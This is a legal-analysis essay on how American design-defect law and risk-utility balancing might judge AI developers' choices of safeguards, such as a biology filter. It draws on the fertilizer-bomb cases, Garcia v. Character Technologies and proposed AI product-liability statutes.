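# Risk-utility balancing and reasonable alternative safeguards for general-purpose AI models

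## The design-defect test and the safeguards it would judge

Most American courts use risk-utility balancing to decide whether a product's design is defective. A court compares the manufacturer's design with a safer one it could have sold, and asks whether the harm the safer design would have prevented outweighed its drawbacks. Judges developed the method in cases about cars, lawnmowers and construction machinery, but it also fits a choice that AI developers face. Suppose a company has trained a capable general-purpose model, meaning an AI model that can do many kinds of task and that other firms can build into many products. The company can release the model as it is, or it can add a filter, a separate program that checks each request and blocks those that look like attempts to make a dangerous pathogen. The filter costs money to run and will sometimes block a student or a vaccine researcher.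 Without it, there is a small chance that somebody will use the model to help start an epidemic. Very many people get a modest benefit from the model either way. If the epidemic happened, a design-defect claim against the company would depend on how these benefits, burdens and risks compare.

### Three kinds of defect

American law divides product defects into manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn. *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (Tobriner, 1978), the California Supreme Court opinion on which that state's test still rests, gives an example of each from earlier cases. The one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes has a manufacturing defect, because it differs from what its maker intended. An earth-moving machine without rear-view mirrors has a design defect, which every machine of the line shares. A telescope sold with poor instructions for fitting its sun filter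 involves a failure to warn.

A court can identify a manufacturing defect by comparing the broken unit with the maker's own plans. It cannot judge a design that way, because every unit matches the plans, so it needs an outside standard. A corrupted copy of an AI model would have a manufacturing defect, but a model released without a biology filter is what its developer meant to release. Warnings also do little in the epidemic case, because the person who would read them wants to do the harm, so the remaining basis for a claim is a design defect.

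Courts have used two outside standards to judge a product's design. The simpler one is the consumer-expectations test. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a standard California jury instruction, the plaintiff must show that the product performed less safely than an ordinary consumer would have expected when it was used or misused in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Jurors need only their own experience to apply the test. Peters (2013), in the practitioner's guide *Products-liability jury instructions*, describes a case in which a loading-dock plate collapsed on a worker hours after a forklift had struck it. The court thought that a juror who had never seen such a plate could still conclude that nobody expects one to collapse like that.

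The consumer-expectations test works less well when the complaint is technical. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), as Peters recounts, the California Supreme Court held that ordinary drivers have no basis for expecting a car's frame to behave in any particular way in an unusual collision, and that jurors should weigh risks and benefits instead. In air-bag cases, one appeal court refused to apply the consumer-expectations test to a bag that inflated in a low-speed crash, while another allowed it for a bag that failed to inflate in a head-on crash.

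Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, object to the consumer expectations test more broadly. When a product works exactly as intended and still injures someone, they argue, asking whether the accident disappointed expectations leaves the result to the jury's whim. Tobriner kept the test as a minimum but acknowledged a different limit, quoting a scholar's remark that a consumer may have "no idea how safe the product could be made." That describes most users of AI models fairly well. A chatbot that encouraged a user to commit suicide might fail the test without expert evidence. Whether a model should have withheld one step of a laboratory procedure seems much closer to the question about the car frame in *Soule*, and courts would probably apply the other standard, risk-utility balancing.

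### The Hand formula and section 2(b)

The arithmetic behind risk-utility balancing comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit case about the *Anna C*, a barge that sank in New York Harbor in January 1944. Its attendant had been ashore for about twenty-one hours when it broke loose, after workers from a tug had adjusted its lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near the barge's bottom. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving it unattended.

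Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

He put no numbers into the formula. He observed that P rises in a storm or a crowded harbor, and that B includes more than wages, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison" and the bargee has to go ashore at times. Because the harbor was busy in wartime and it was working hours, the court held that the owner should have had someone aboard. The owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

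American courts had been judging product designs by this kind of balancing for some thirty years when Twerski and Henderson began restating the rule in 1992. They were the Reporters, or drafters, of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it, though courts often do. They say they set out to put the essence of Hand's formula in plain words. They kept "negligence" and "fault" out of the rule itself because many courts were attached to the phrase "strict liability" and might have rejected the whole project if those words had appeared.

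The result was section 2(b), which *Design Defects Under the Proposed Section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third)* (Dreier, 1997) quotes from a late draft. Under this section, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and "the omission of the alternative design renders the product not reasonably safe." Like the barge attendant, the alternative design is the precaution that somebody could have taken, and its drawbacks are the burden, B.

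### A ten-dollar saw guard

Suppose a manufacturer sells a power saw with no guard over the blade, and one saw in every 10,000 causes an injury that costs $300,000. A guard would prevent the injury and add $10 to the cost of each saw. The expected harm per saw is

(1 ÷ 10,000) × $300,000 = $30.

The precaution costs $10 and prevents $30 of harm, so B is less than P × L and the unguarded saw is defective. Over 10,000 saws, leaving out the precaution saves the manufacturer $100,000 and costs its customers $300,000.

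Few guards stop every injury, so the more useful form of the formula counts only the risk that the precaution removes:

B < (P without the guard − P with it) × L.

A guard that prevented half the injuries would avert $15 per saw and still be worth fitting. One that prevented a quarter would avert $7.50, and the manufacturer could reasonably leave it off. If the guard gets in the way of certain cuts, and the average buyer would pay $25 to avoid that, B rises to $35 and even a perfect guard fails the test. The answer also depends on the accident rate. At one injury per 30,000 saws, a perfect $10 guard would just break even.

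The saw's value doesn't affect this calculation because it is the same for both designs and cancels out. Suppose each saw is worth $500 to its buyer beyond the price. The unguarded saw then provides a net benefit of $470 per buyer, which is better than having no saw at all. It is still defective, because the guarded saw would have provided $490.

Twerski and Henderson call this the marginal approach. The court asks whether the manufacturer could have sold a safer, cost-effective version of the same kind of product. They contrast it with an aggregative approach, in which the court would ask whether a whole category of product does more harm than good, and they write that American courts have never imposed liability on that basis. So a saw maker cannot excuse a missing guard by pointing to the houses people have built with its saws. Nor can an injured carpenter win by showing that saws in general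 hurt many people, if nobody could have made the saw that injured him safer at a sensible price.

For the model with the optional biology filter, the two designs to compare are the model with the filter and the model without it. Both give the same help with programming, translation and homework, except where the filter blocks something by mistake, so that shared help doesn't affect the comparison. The filter's disadvantages are the expense of running it and the legitimate work it blocks. Its benefit is the part of the epidemic risk it would have removed, which may be much less than the whole risk that AI adds to biology.

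Dreier, a New Jersey appeals judge who otherwise defended section 2(b), pointed out a gap in the marginal approach. Some products are egregiously unsafe, or nearly useless, and have no safer version. They are hard to condemn under a rule that always requires proof of a better design. An AI model would raise the same difficulty if no safeguard made it acceptably safe and the only better course was to keep it off the market.

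### California's factors and the burden of proof

California judges use instruction 1204 from the Judicial Council of California (2024), the policymaking body of the state's courts, to explain the balancing to jurors. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. If the plaintiff proves all three, the jury must find for the plaintiff unless the defendant proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors are to consider the gravity and likelihood of the potential harm, the feasibility of a safer alternative design at the time of manufacture, the alternative's cost and disadvantages, and any other factors the judge adds. The council's July supplement revised none of its products-liability instructions (Judicial Council of California, 2026).

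The five factors come from *Barker*, a case about an accident with a high-lift loader, a machine like a large forklift. In 1970, Ray Barker was filling in for the loader's regular operator on a sloping building site. He was raising a load of lumber when the loader seemed to tip. His coworkers shouted to him to jump, he did, and a falling piece of lumber struck him. His experts said the loader lacked outriggers to brace it against the ground, a roll bar and seat belts, an automatic lock on the leveling lever, and a "park" position on the transmission.

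The gravity and likelihood of harm are L and P in Hand's formula. The loader's manufacturer disputed the likelihood, saying the machine was stable on the ground it was meant for. In the filter case, the gravity is enormous and hardly disputed, while the likelihood is very small and there is no accident record to estimate it from. Jurors do not have to multiply the two, and instruction 1204 contains no formula.

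A competitor offered outriggers as an option on a taller loader, which helped Barker show that they were feasible. For a model, the comparable evidence would be that a working biology filter existed on the day of release, and a filter invented two years later would not count.

Cost means money, while disadvantages cover everything else that the alternative makes worse. The loader's makers relied heavily on disadvantages. Their experts testified that seat belts would stop an operator from getting out quickly in an emergency, and that outriggers would merely have turned the loader into a crane. Tobriner cited another case in which moving a car's fuel tank might have prevented one explosion but raised the danger in more common crashes. The main disadvantage of most AI safeguards is over-refusal, which means declining legitimate requests. Some of the blocked work could be protective, as when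 a filter stops a vaccine researcher, so a safeguard can add risk as well as remove it.

The notes to instruction 1204 also settle two points that AI developers would probably raise, industry custom and misuse. Evidence of what competitors do is admissible if it reflects real research and experience about how to balance safety, cost and function, but a manufacturer may not use it merely to show that it behaved no worse than its rivals. An AI developer therefore could not rely only on the fact that no other lab filters certain requests. Misuse is a complete defense only if the defendant proves that it was unforeseeable and was the sole cause of the injury. A company that had built a biology filter and then left it off would have difficulty proving that the misuse was unforeseeable.

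Jurors must decide whether "the benefits of the [product]'s design outweigh the risks of the design," and a juror could take that to mean weighing the whole product. But three of the five factors concern the alternative, which favors a marginal reading, where jurors weigh what would change if the developer had used the alternative design. The two readings will often give the same verdict for a saw, but they could easily diverge for a model that very many people find useful. If jurors weighed the whole product, the model's total benefits would outweigh almost any small chance of disaster, and the developer could justify leaving out nearly any safeguard. The marginal reading is therefore better, and the rest of the analysis depends on it.

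California and the Restatement assign the burden of proof differently. Tobriner put it on the manufacturer once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, because the feasibility and cost of alternatives are technical matters "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer." Under section 2(b) of the Restatement, the plaintiff must produce the alternative. Twerski and Henderson report that in the overwhelming majority of states a design claim reaches the jury only if the plaintiff offers plausible proof of an alternative, although they acknowledged in an earlier article, *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, that the requirement covers most design cases but not all.

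Dreier thought that shifting the burden of proof seldom matters, since jurors rarely end a trial evenly undecided. That may be true of saws and loaders, but it is less convincing for a catastrophe that has never happened, because people may not know how likely it was, and whoever carries the burden then loses. *Barker*'s reason for the shift also seems stronger here, because the developer holds the test results and usage records, and an outsider would struggle to show what a filter would have caught. But even in California the plaintiff has to prove causation first, which could be the hardest step if the attacker also had textbooks and other models available.

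Lawyers still disagree about whether the design-defect test differs from ordinary negligence. Tobriner insisted that it does, because the jury judges the product and not the maker's conduct, and a careful manufacturer is still liable if the design proves unsafe in hindsight. Dreier came to think the distinction was empty and stopped trying to explain it to juries. Rothstein and Coleman (2022), in *Differentiating Strict Products Liability's Cost-Benefit Analysis from Negligence*, disagree with Dreier and describe five standards that keep the balancing but are stricter than negligence. The dispute matters most to a developer that tested its model conscientiously and missed something. Twerski and Henderson report that most American courts do not hold sellers responsible for information that was unavailable at the time of sale.

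### Models and their safeguards

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes a model as a complex mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. Older commercial models were narrow. One might steer a car or diagnose a disease, but not both. The developer of a general-purpose model, which Ramakrishnan and many others call a foundation model, first trains it on an enormous body of data that includes much of the text on the internet. The developer then improves it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, and fine-tuning, which is further training on more specialized data. The result is a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the developer. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send in requests, or publish them for anyone to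 download.

Developers can add safeguards at several points along this path. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. A filter is a separate classifier that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge or skills, such as how to make a virus spread more easily. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to some users first, perhaps vetted testers, and to others later. Withholding the weights means that outsiders can use the model but cannot copy or modify it. These measures partly depend on one another. A filter on the developer's servers gives no protection once other people run the weights on their own machines, whereas the effects of refusal training and unlearning remain in the weights unless someone retrains the model to undo them. In a lawsuit, any of the five could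 be the alternative safeguard, meaning the specific measure that the developer did not take and that the court compares with what the developer did.

A judge, a jury or a regulator might make this comparison. In a lawsuit, the judge can first dismiss a claim that offers no plausible alternative, and jurors then weigh the remaining evidence. It is disputed whether a model counts as a "product" for this purpose, and Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on negligence instead, partly because it takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to outsiders. A court applying negligence would still compare a precaution's burden with the harm it would have averted, as in Hand's formula. A regulator could make the same comparison before a model is released. Ramakrishnan argues that government bodies or neutral experts urgently need the power to check developers' work at that stage, because current regulation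 before release is weak.

The developer has to decide whether to switch the filter on before any judge, juror or regulator considers the question, and when no one has been hurt. It usually knows more about the model than any of them ever will. It also pays for the filter, while most of the harm from an epidemic would fall on other people.

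## When the law holds a developer to the test

A court reaches risk-utility balancing only after settling some earlier questions. Suppose the epidemic happens, and a victim's family sues the developer that left its biology filter off. The family must show that the model is a product, or else sue in negligence. It must also explain why the developer should be liable for someone else's crime. A judge who is not persuaded on that last point can dismiss the lawsuit without comparing the filtered and unfiltered models.

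### Whether a model is a product

Product liability developed around physical objects. The second Restatement of Torts, which Florida follows, does not define a product but gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The third defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption." Other things, such as electricity, can also qualify if their distribution and use are similar enough. A language model is not tangible, and most customers never receive a copy of one.

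The best-known ruling on the question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character Technologies runs an app on which people chat with AI characters. Sewell Setzer III started using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and became deeply attached to a character modeled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself the following February, moments after his last exchange with the character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. Judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025 on the defendants' motions to dismiss, so she took Garcia's allegations as true and decided only whether they could support a claim.

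The company argued that its app was a service. Conway began with the general rule that courts do not treat ideas, words or images as products. One court had rejected a mother's product claim over a video game that she said inspired a player to stab her son, because the harm came from the game's expressive content. But courts also separate that content from whatever delivers it. A Florida trial judge had treated the Lyft app as a product in a suit by a person hit by a Lyft driver, because the plaintiff blamed the app for distracting the driver, not for any idea in it.

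Conway divided Garcia's allegations in the same way. Some concerned content, such as the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. Others concerned design, including that the app did not confirm users' ages, that it gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and that its characters imitated human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app," but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it.

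Lawyers have described this holding differently. In *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the law firm Winston & Strawn gives a narrow version, in which the defect must lie in the app's design. Garcia's lawyers said in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit* (2025) that the judge had reached the core issue of whether the language model behind the app is a defective product. The narrow version is accurate for this part of the order, which is about an app and leaves open whether a model is a product on its own.

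Conway's ruling on Google, which did not make the app, gives some support to the broader version. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, and that Google later supplied technology and specialized computing power without which the app could not have existed. Under the rule Conway applied, the maker of a component is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building the component into a finished product that became defective as a result. Conway allowed the claim to go ahead, and the alleged defect was the humanlike character of the language model itself. She added that Google would not have been a component maker if the startup had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model and helps other firms build it into their apps could easily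 be in Google's position.

A missing biology filter could fall on either side of Conway's line. It resembles the missing option to exclude indecent content, which she counted as a design choice. But the harm would come through information the model supplied, and the developer would compare its model to a microbiology textbook. The first comparison seems better, because the family would be complaining that the company failed to screen requests, and a textbook's publisher has no requests to screen. Still, a written answer that helps a criminal is much closer to an "idea" than a missing age check is, so another judge could reasonably disagree.

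The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, summarizes their motion. The defendants said courts had consistently dismissed negligence and product claims against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. They also argued that a win for Garcia would violate users' right to receive the chatbot's speech. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants relied on analogies to video games and social media and never explained why words strung together by a language model are expressive. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory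 and notes that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately.

Conway did not list Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them, among the main defenses. The law fits a chatbot poorly because the company's own model composes the answers. It would fit better if a model had only repeated a passage somebody else wrote.

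Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the order. As a trial judge's preliminary ruling, it does not bind other courts. Ramakrishnan lists another suit against Character Technologies, filed in federal court in Colorado in September 2025. He also lists two suits over ChatGPT in California's state courts, *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, and *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, filed that November. Like *Garcia*, these early suits mostly involve people who came to harm through their own conversations with a chatbot, whereas the family in the epidemic case may never have used the model.

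### Product liability or negligence

Legal scholars disagree about which body of law should govern. Catherine Sharkey, a torts scholar at New York University, argued for product liability in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024). She starts with medical devices, which American law already governs through both federal regulation and lawsuits. Some of these devices now contain software that changes as it learns from use, so approval before sale cannot settle whether they are safe. Sharkey wants regulators to rely more on surveillance after sale. While that system develops, product liability suits would bring out information about harm and deter carelessness.

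That seems sensible for a single-purpose device overseen by an agency. Ramakrishnan points out that most of the scholarship on AI liability, including Sharkey's article, concerns such narrow systems, and he thinks product liability fits general-purpose models badly. One of his objections is that product liability applies only to things a company distributes commercially, and a developer can cause harm without doing so. A thief might copy a model's weights from a badly protected server. The developer might lose control of a powerful model while using it inside the company before release. Or it might post the weights online for anyone to download free, with no business purpose. If the developer was careless in any of these situations, a negligence claim can address that directly, whether or not anyone sold anything.

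Ramakrishnan also objects to product liability's special focus on consumers and to its distinction between a product and its maker's procedures, which creates problems for safeguards such as monitoring. The focus on consumers would not necessarily bar claims by the epidemic's victims. Florida's Supreme Court extended strict product liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976, and Conway cited that decision. The focus on consumers could matter more when a court decides whose benefits to count.

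Negligence has weaknesses too, and Ramakrishnan would have courts fix two of them. It often gives no remedy for purely economic or emotional harm, so he would widen the developer's duty to cover such harm when a model behaves in a way that closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Negligence also requires proof of what the developer did wrong, which can be very hard to find inside a model. He would therefore borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability. If a model did something much like an intentional tort or crime, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, the plaintiff could reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness.

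The malfunction doctrine might not help the family much in the epidemic case. A model that answers a malicious user's question has arguably done what it was asked, so the family would still have to identify the precaution the developer should have taken. For a paid service that runs on the developer's own servers, the choice between product liability and negligence may therefore affect the comparison of safeguards less than the scholarly debate suggests. The choice matters a great deal when weights are stolen or the developer uses the model internally. Strict liability, which would make the developer pay however careful it had been, raises the separate issue of who pays for a model's wider benefits.

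### The fertilizer bombs

Whichever claim the family chose, the developer would reply that the person who released the pathogen caused the epidemic. Fertilizer makers made the same argument after two terrorist bombings in the 1990s, and they won both times. In those cases, too, the product was useful to very many people, the misuse was rare and terrible, and the plaintiffs could point to a specific safeguard the makers had left out.

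A truck bomb destroyed the Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City on April 19, 1995, and killed 168 people. The bombers used ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer that can explode when mixed with fuel oil. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc.* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma considered a suit by 253 named plaintiffs against ICI, which they said had made the ammonium nitrate. They said ICI sold it to a company called Farmland, which sold it to a farmers' cooperative in McPherson, Kansas, where one of the bombers bought it under a false name.

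The plaintiffs described two safer designs. In 1968 Samuel Porter had patented a way to make ammonium nitrate non-detonable by blending in 5 to 10 percent diammonium phosphate, and ICI, under an earlier name, had run the tests that supported the patent. The other design was a denser form of ammonium nitrate that would not absorb enough fuel oil to explode. ICI's parent company was selling a dense form in Britain by 1969. The plaintiffs also alleged decades of warnings. At a 1970 industry symposium chaired by an ICI representative, a speaker said that somebody could drive a 20-ton truckload of ammonium nitrate into a town.

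Chief Judge David Russell dismissed the case in July 1996, before hearing any evidence. His main reason was that the bombing was a "supervening cause," which in Oklahoma means an event that was independent of the defendant's act, sufficient by itself to bring about the harm, and not reasonably foreseeable. ICI's product might have made the bombing easier, he wrote, but did not prompt anyone to plan it. He accepted that ICI could have foreseen that some criminal somewhere in the country might try to make a bomb from ammonium nitrate, but he did not think that was enough. ICI had sold the material as fertilizer through a Kansas farm cooperative, so it had much less reason to expect a bomber among the customers than if it had sold labeled explosives in New York or Washington.

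The plaintiffs had also relied on the Hand formula to show that ICI owed them a duty of care. Russell replied that courts use the formula to decide whether someone has breached a duty, and that he could find no Oklahoma Supreme Court case that used it to decide whether a duty exists. Oklahoma law does not normally require people to guard against other people's crimes. He recognized exceptions for defendants who have a special relationship with the victim and for those whose own act has created "a recognizable high degree of risk," but found that neither applied. The law can therefore leave a precaution optional even when its burden is far smaller than the expected harm it would prevent, because a court that finds no duty does not compare B with P × L.

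The design-defect claim failed partly for a different reason. Oklahoma judged defects by consumer expectations, and the typical buyer of fertilizer was a farmer. Russell held that the missing additive did not make the product any more dangerous than a farmer would have expected. The case shows why the choice between the two design tests matters, since a farmer's expectations have very little to do with the safety of people in an office building in another state.

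The federal appeals court for the region affirmed the dismissal in 1998. The Third Circuit drew on that reasoning in *Port Auths. of NY & NJ v. Arcadian Corp* (1999), a case about the bomb that killed six people in the garage of the World Trade Center on February 26, 1993. The Port Authority, which owned the building, sued the companies that had allegedly made two fertilizers used in the bomb, ammonium nitrate and urea.

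The Port Authority had an even stronger record on its proposed alternative, which was again Porter's additive. It alleged that the additive would have added only a nominal cost. Anyone could use the process royalty-free after the patent entered the public domain in 1985. Legislators in several states had tried to require such additives after antiwar protesters bombed a University of Wisconsin building, but fertilizer makers had helped defeat the bills. Britain and Ireland had responded to terrorist bombings by limiting the nitrate in fertilizer and requiring additives. The Port Authority also alleged that similar additives were known to work for urea.

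Judge Roth and her colleagues affirmed the dismissal under both New York and New Jersey law. It did not matter whether the plaintiff called its claim negligence or product liability, because New Jersey's product liability statute covered both and New York treated them as functionally equivalent for design defects.

Several of the court's reasons concerned duty. The fertilizer was a raw material that was not explosive until the terrorists mixed it with other chemicals, and the maker of a harmless component has no duty to stop a buyer from turning it into something dangerous. The fertilizer was safe for its intended purpose, and the companies "had no control over the fertilizer once it was sold." New Jersey holds manufacturers responsible for "objectively foreseeable" misuse. The court held that this means misuse that the industry's general experience would lead one to anticipate. Because there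 had been only one accidental explosion, one American bombing almost thirty years earlier and scattered attacks abroad, the court considered the World Trade Center bombing no more than a remote possibility. The companies knew of earlier fertilizer bombs, but that showed only subjective foresight.

New York law was harsher still. The court relied on a case in which someone had put cyanide in Tylenol capsules. The plaintiff had proposed a good alternative design, the solid caplet, which is harder to tamper with. The manufacturer still had no duty to design against tampering, even though someone had tampered with the same product in the same way four years earlier.

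Finally, the court held that the terrorists had broken the chain of causation, and said that any wider duty should come from the legislature. It openly treated duty and proximate cause as questions of fairness and policy, which a judge may decide without a jury, and this probably affected the result. The trial judge had remarked at oral argument, "I can't believe a jury not bringing recovery on the facts of this case," although the appeals court read this as speculation about a trial, not a view of the law.

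Neither court weighed the additive's drawbacks. That question might have been closer than the plaintiffs' pleadings suggest. In a study of explosives, the National Academies said an ideal treatment would leave the fertilizer just as useful on a farm and no more toxic or flammable, with negligible effects on the environment. Failing to meet any of these requirements would be a "disadvantage" under California's jury instruction, and jurors could have considered it if the cases had reached them.

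### The stolen anthrax

Florida's courts took a different approach to another terrorist attack. Robert Stevens died in the fall of 2001 after inhaling anthrax that somebody had mailed to his workplace. According to a case summary by the public broadcaster WFSU, *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens* (2008), his widow sued the federal government and the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organization, for carelessness in storing, securing or transporting anthrax. The defendants argued, much as ICI had, that they were not responsible for a third party's wrongdoing when they had no special relationship with the victim.

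The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked the Florida Supreme Court whether a laboratory that handles "ultra-hazardous materials" owes the general public a duty of reasonable care to prevent the unauthorized interception and release of those materials. The Florida court answered yes in October 2008. Because Florida recognizes a duty "whenever a human endeavor creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others," the widow did not need to show a special relationship. She still had to prove that the laboratories had been careless and that their carelessness had led to her husband's death.

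Conway used the same rule in *Garcia*. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of her son, and Conway found that she had cited no authority for basing a duty on the company's control over its app instead. But the defendants did have a duty under the broader rule, because by releasing the app they had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. They had to either lessen the risk or see that others took sufficient precautions.

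Florida and the fertilizer cases differ partly because the states' laws differ. Oklahoma starts with the rule that nobody has to anticipate crime and then makes exceptions, while Florida starts with the risk that the defendant created. The facts were different too. Anthrax is dangerous by itself, and the laboratories were supposed to keep it locked up. Fertilizer is harmless as sold, and its makers had willingly parted with it.

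### A model the developer can still monitor

A general-purpose model doesn't match either set of facts exactly, and the way the developer releases it makes a big difference.

Stolen weights are the closest parallel to the Florida anthrax case. The developer had custody of something outsiders were not supposed to have, and a court would ask whether the developer guarded it carefully enough. The analogy is limited because the Florida court answered a question about ultra-hazardous materials, and a general-purpose model is used mostly for things like code and homework. It would be much stronger for a model that its developer had withheld because tests showed it could help with biological weapons.

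Published weights look more like fertilizer, because once people have downloaded them, the developer can't see how they are used or take them back. A user who retrains the model to remove its refusals has also altered it, and the New York rule in *Arcadian* protects a manufacturer from liability for harm caused by substantial alterations made after the product leaves its hands, even foreseeable ones. The developer did have control when it chose to publish, but ICI also had control when it chose to ship ammonium nitrate without the additive, and that didn't help the plaintiffs.

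A model that runs on the developer's own servers is the hardest to classify. The developer willingly supplies it to the public, as the fertilizer makers did with their product, but keeps control of it. Every request passes through the developer's computers, where it could read the request, refuse it or close the account. The developer can also try to filter out a poisoner's requests while answering a vaccine researcher's, whereas fertilizer works the same way for a farmer and a bomber. The developer's continuing control removes one of the main reasons for the result in *Arcadian*, which was that the makers had no control after sale. It also weakens any argument based on the New York rule about later alterations, which applies to a product that has left its maker's "possession and control." The Port Authority had argued that fertilizer makers should warn their distributors to confirm that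 buyers had lawful purposes, but the Third Circuit could find no case that supported such a duty. A developer that serves users directly has no distributor to warn and could check their purposes itself.

The developer would still have good arguments. It could call the model's answer a component, since the attacker would also need a pathogen, equipment and laboratory skill. It could also say that the fertilizer plaintiffs lost even though they could point to real bombings, while no one has yet started an epidemic with a model's help. If several bombings left the next one "remote or theoretical," a first AI-assisted epidemic seems even more so. The family would answer that developers test their models for exactly this misuse and build filters against it. Under New Jersey's rule, a single company's worries would count only as subjective foresight. But if most of the industry ran such tests and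 took the results seriously, the tests would start to look like general industry experience, which is what matters under that rule.

On balance the Florida approach fits a hosted model better, because both fertilizer decisions concerned sellers who could do nothing after the sale. This is a judgment about which reasoning is better more than a prediction of how courts will rule. The family would have a fair chance of establishing a duty in Florida, but a judge in Oklahoma or New York could follow precedent and dismiss the same complaint. Even in Florida, a court could find a duty and later hold that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation.

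Courts may face a version of this question before any epidemic occurs. A complaint over the shooting at Florida State University seeks to hold OpenAI responsible for violence against other people, whereas in *Garcia* the person harmed was the chatbot's user, Garcia's son. If Florida law governs, the plaintiffs can cite both the anthrax case and *Garcia*. A gunman's conversations could also help the plaintiffs, since a longer record gives a company more chances to notice a threat than a single technical question does.

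### What a statute would settle

Legislatures can settle whether software is a product, and the European Union has done so. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, defines software as a product, including AI systems, whether a customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. Under the directive, a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability because a third party's act contributed to the damage along with the defect. This rule differs markedly from the fertilizer cases, although the injured person must still show that the defect caused the harm.

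The directive leaves open some of the gaps Ramakrishnan identifies. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist or university that posts weights online would usually fall outside it. A company that publishes weights to attract paying customers might not. A manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that it never placed the product on the market, which would cover most stolen or purely internal models. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, a standard closer to consumer expectations than to risk-utility balancing. A European court could well consider alternative safeguards when it decides what people are entitled to expect, but the directive does not make them central.

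US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide and create a federal product liability claim against their developers. This would end the argument over whether an app is a product or a service, which took up much of *Garcia*.

In July 2026, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published a more detailed text for state legislators to copy, a model bill called the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It would treat every "frontier AI model" as a product, even one delivered as a service, and the developer as its manufacturer. A model qualifies if it can perform tasks in at least two domains of human thinking, such as language and planning, and could cause death, serious injury or major disruption of infrastructure when operating "without meaningful human control." A model built and used for one well-defined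 task in a constrained setting does not qualify.

That definition would most likely cover a model that could help to start an epidemic at somebody's request. Its second half fits the case a little oddly, because the worry is a model that does what a human tells it, but such a model could probably do serious harm without control as well. The definition of a developer is broad too. It includes anyone who has directed a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations, a figure the drafters put in brackets for legislators to adjust. It also includes anyone who develops, maintains or controls a frontier model, so the bill would still cover a company that trained one with less computing power.

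The bill addresses most of the situations that Ramakrishnan says product liability misses. A company that uses a model only for its own purposes counts as a "deployer" and can be liable. Developers that release weights count as manufacturers, even if they don't do so commercially. Courts would have to consider whether the developer protected its weights from theft. The bill also leaves negligence claims in place for anything it does not cover.

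The model bill would also change the rule on alterations. Under *Arcadian*, a manufacturer in New York could rely on a third party's substantial alteration no matter how foreseeable it was. Under the bill, the developer would have to prove that the alteration changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this change caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning would not count, and neither would any modification that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable." Because people are well known to retrain published models to remove their refusals, the bill would take away most of the protection that a developer might otherwise have for an open release.

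However, the bill changes a developer's liability for users' crimes less than it first appears to. Courts would have to consider whether the developer had planned for foreseeable misuse and whether its refusals and filters were reasonably robust against people trying to get around them, which would help a plaintiff prove a defect. But a defendant is liable only to the extent that its acts or omissions were "a proximate cause of the harm," and the Future of Life Institute did not say whether a user's crime breaks the chain of causation. A judge who found *Gaines-Tabb* persuasive could accept that the model was defective under the bill and still dismiss the family's case. Legislators who want a different result could specify in the bill that a foreseeable crime does not break the chain when the missing safeguard was meant to prevent that crime.

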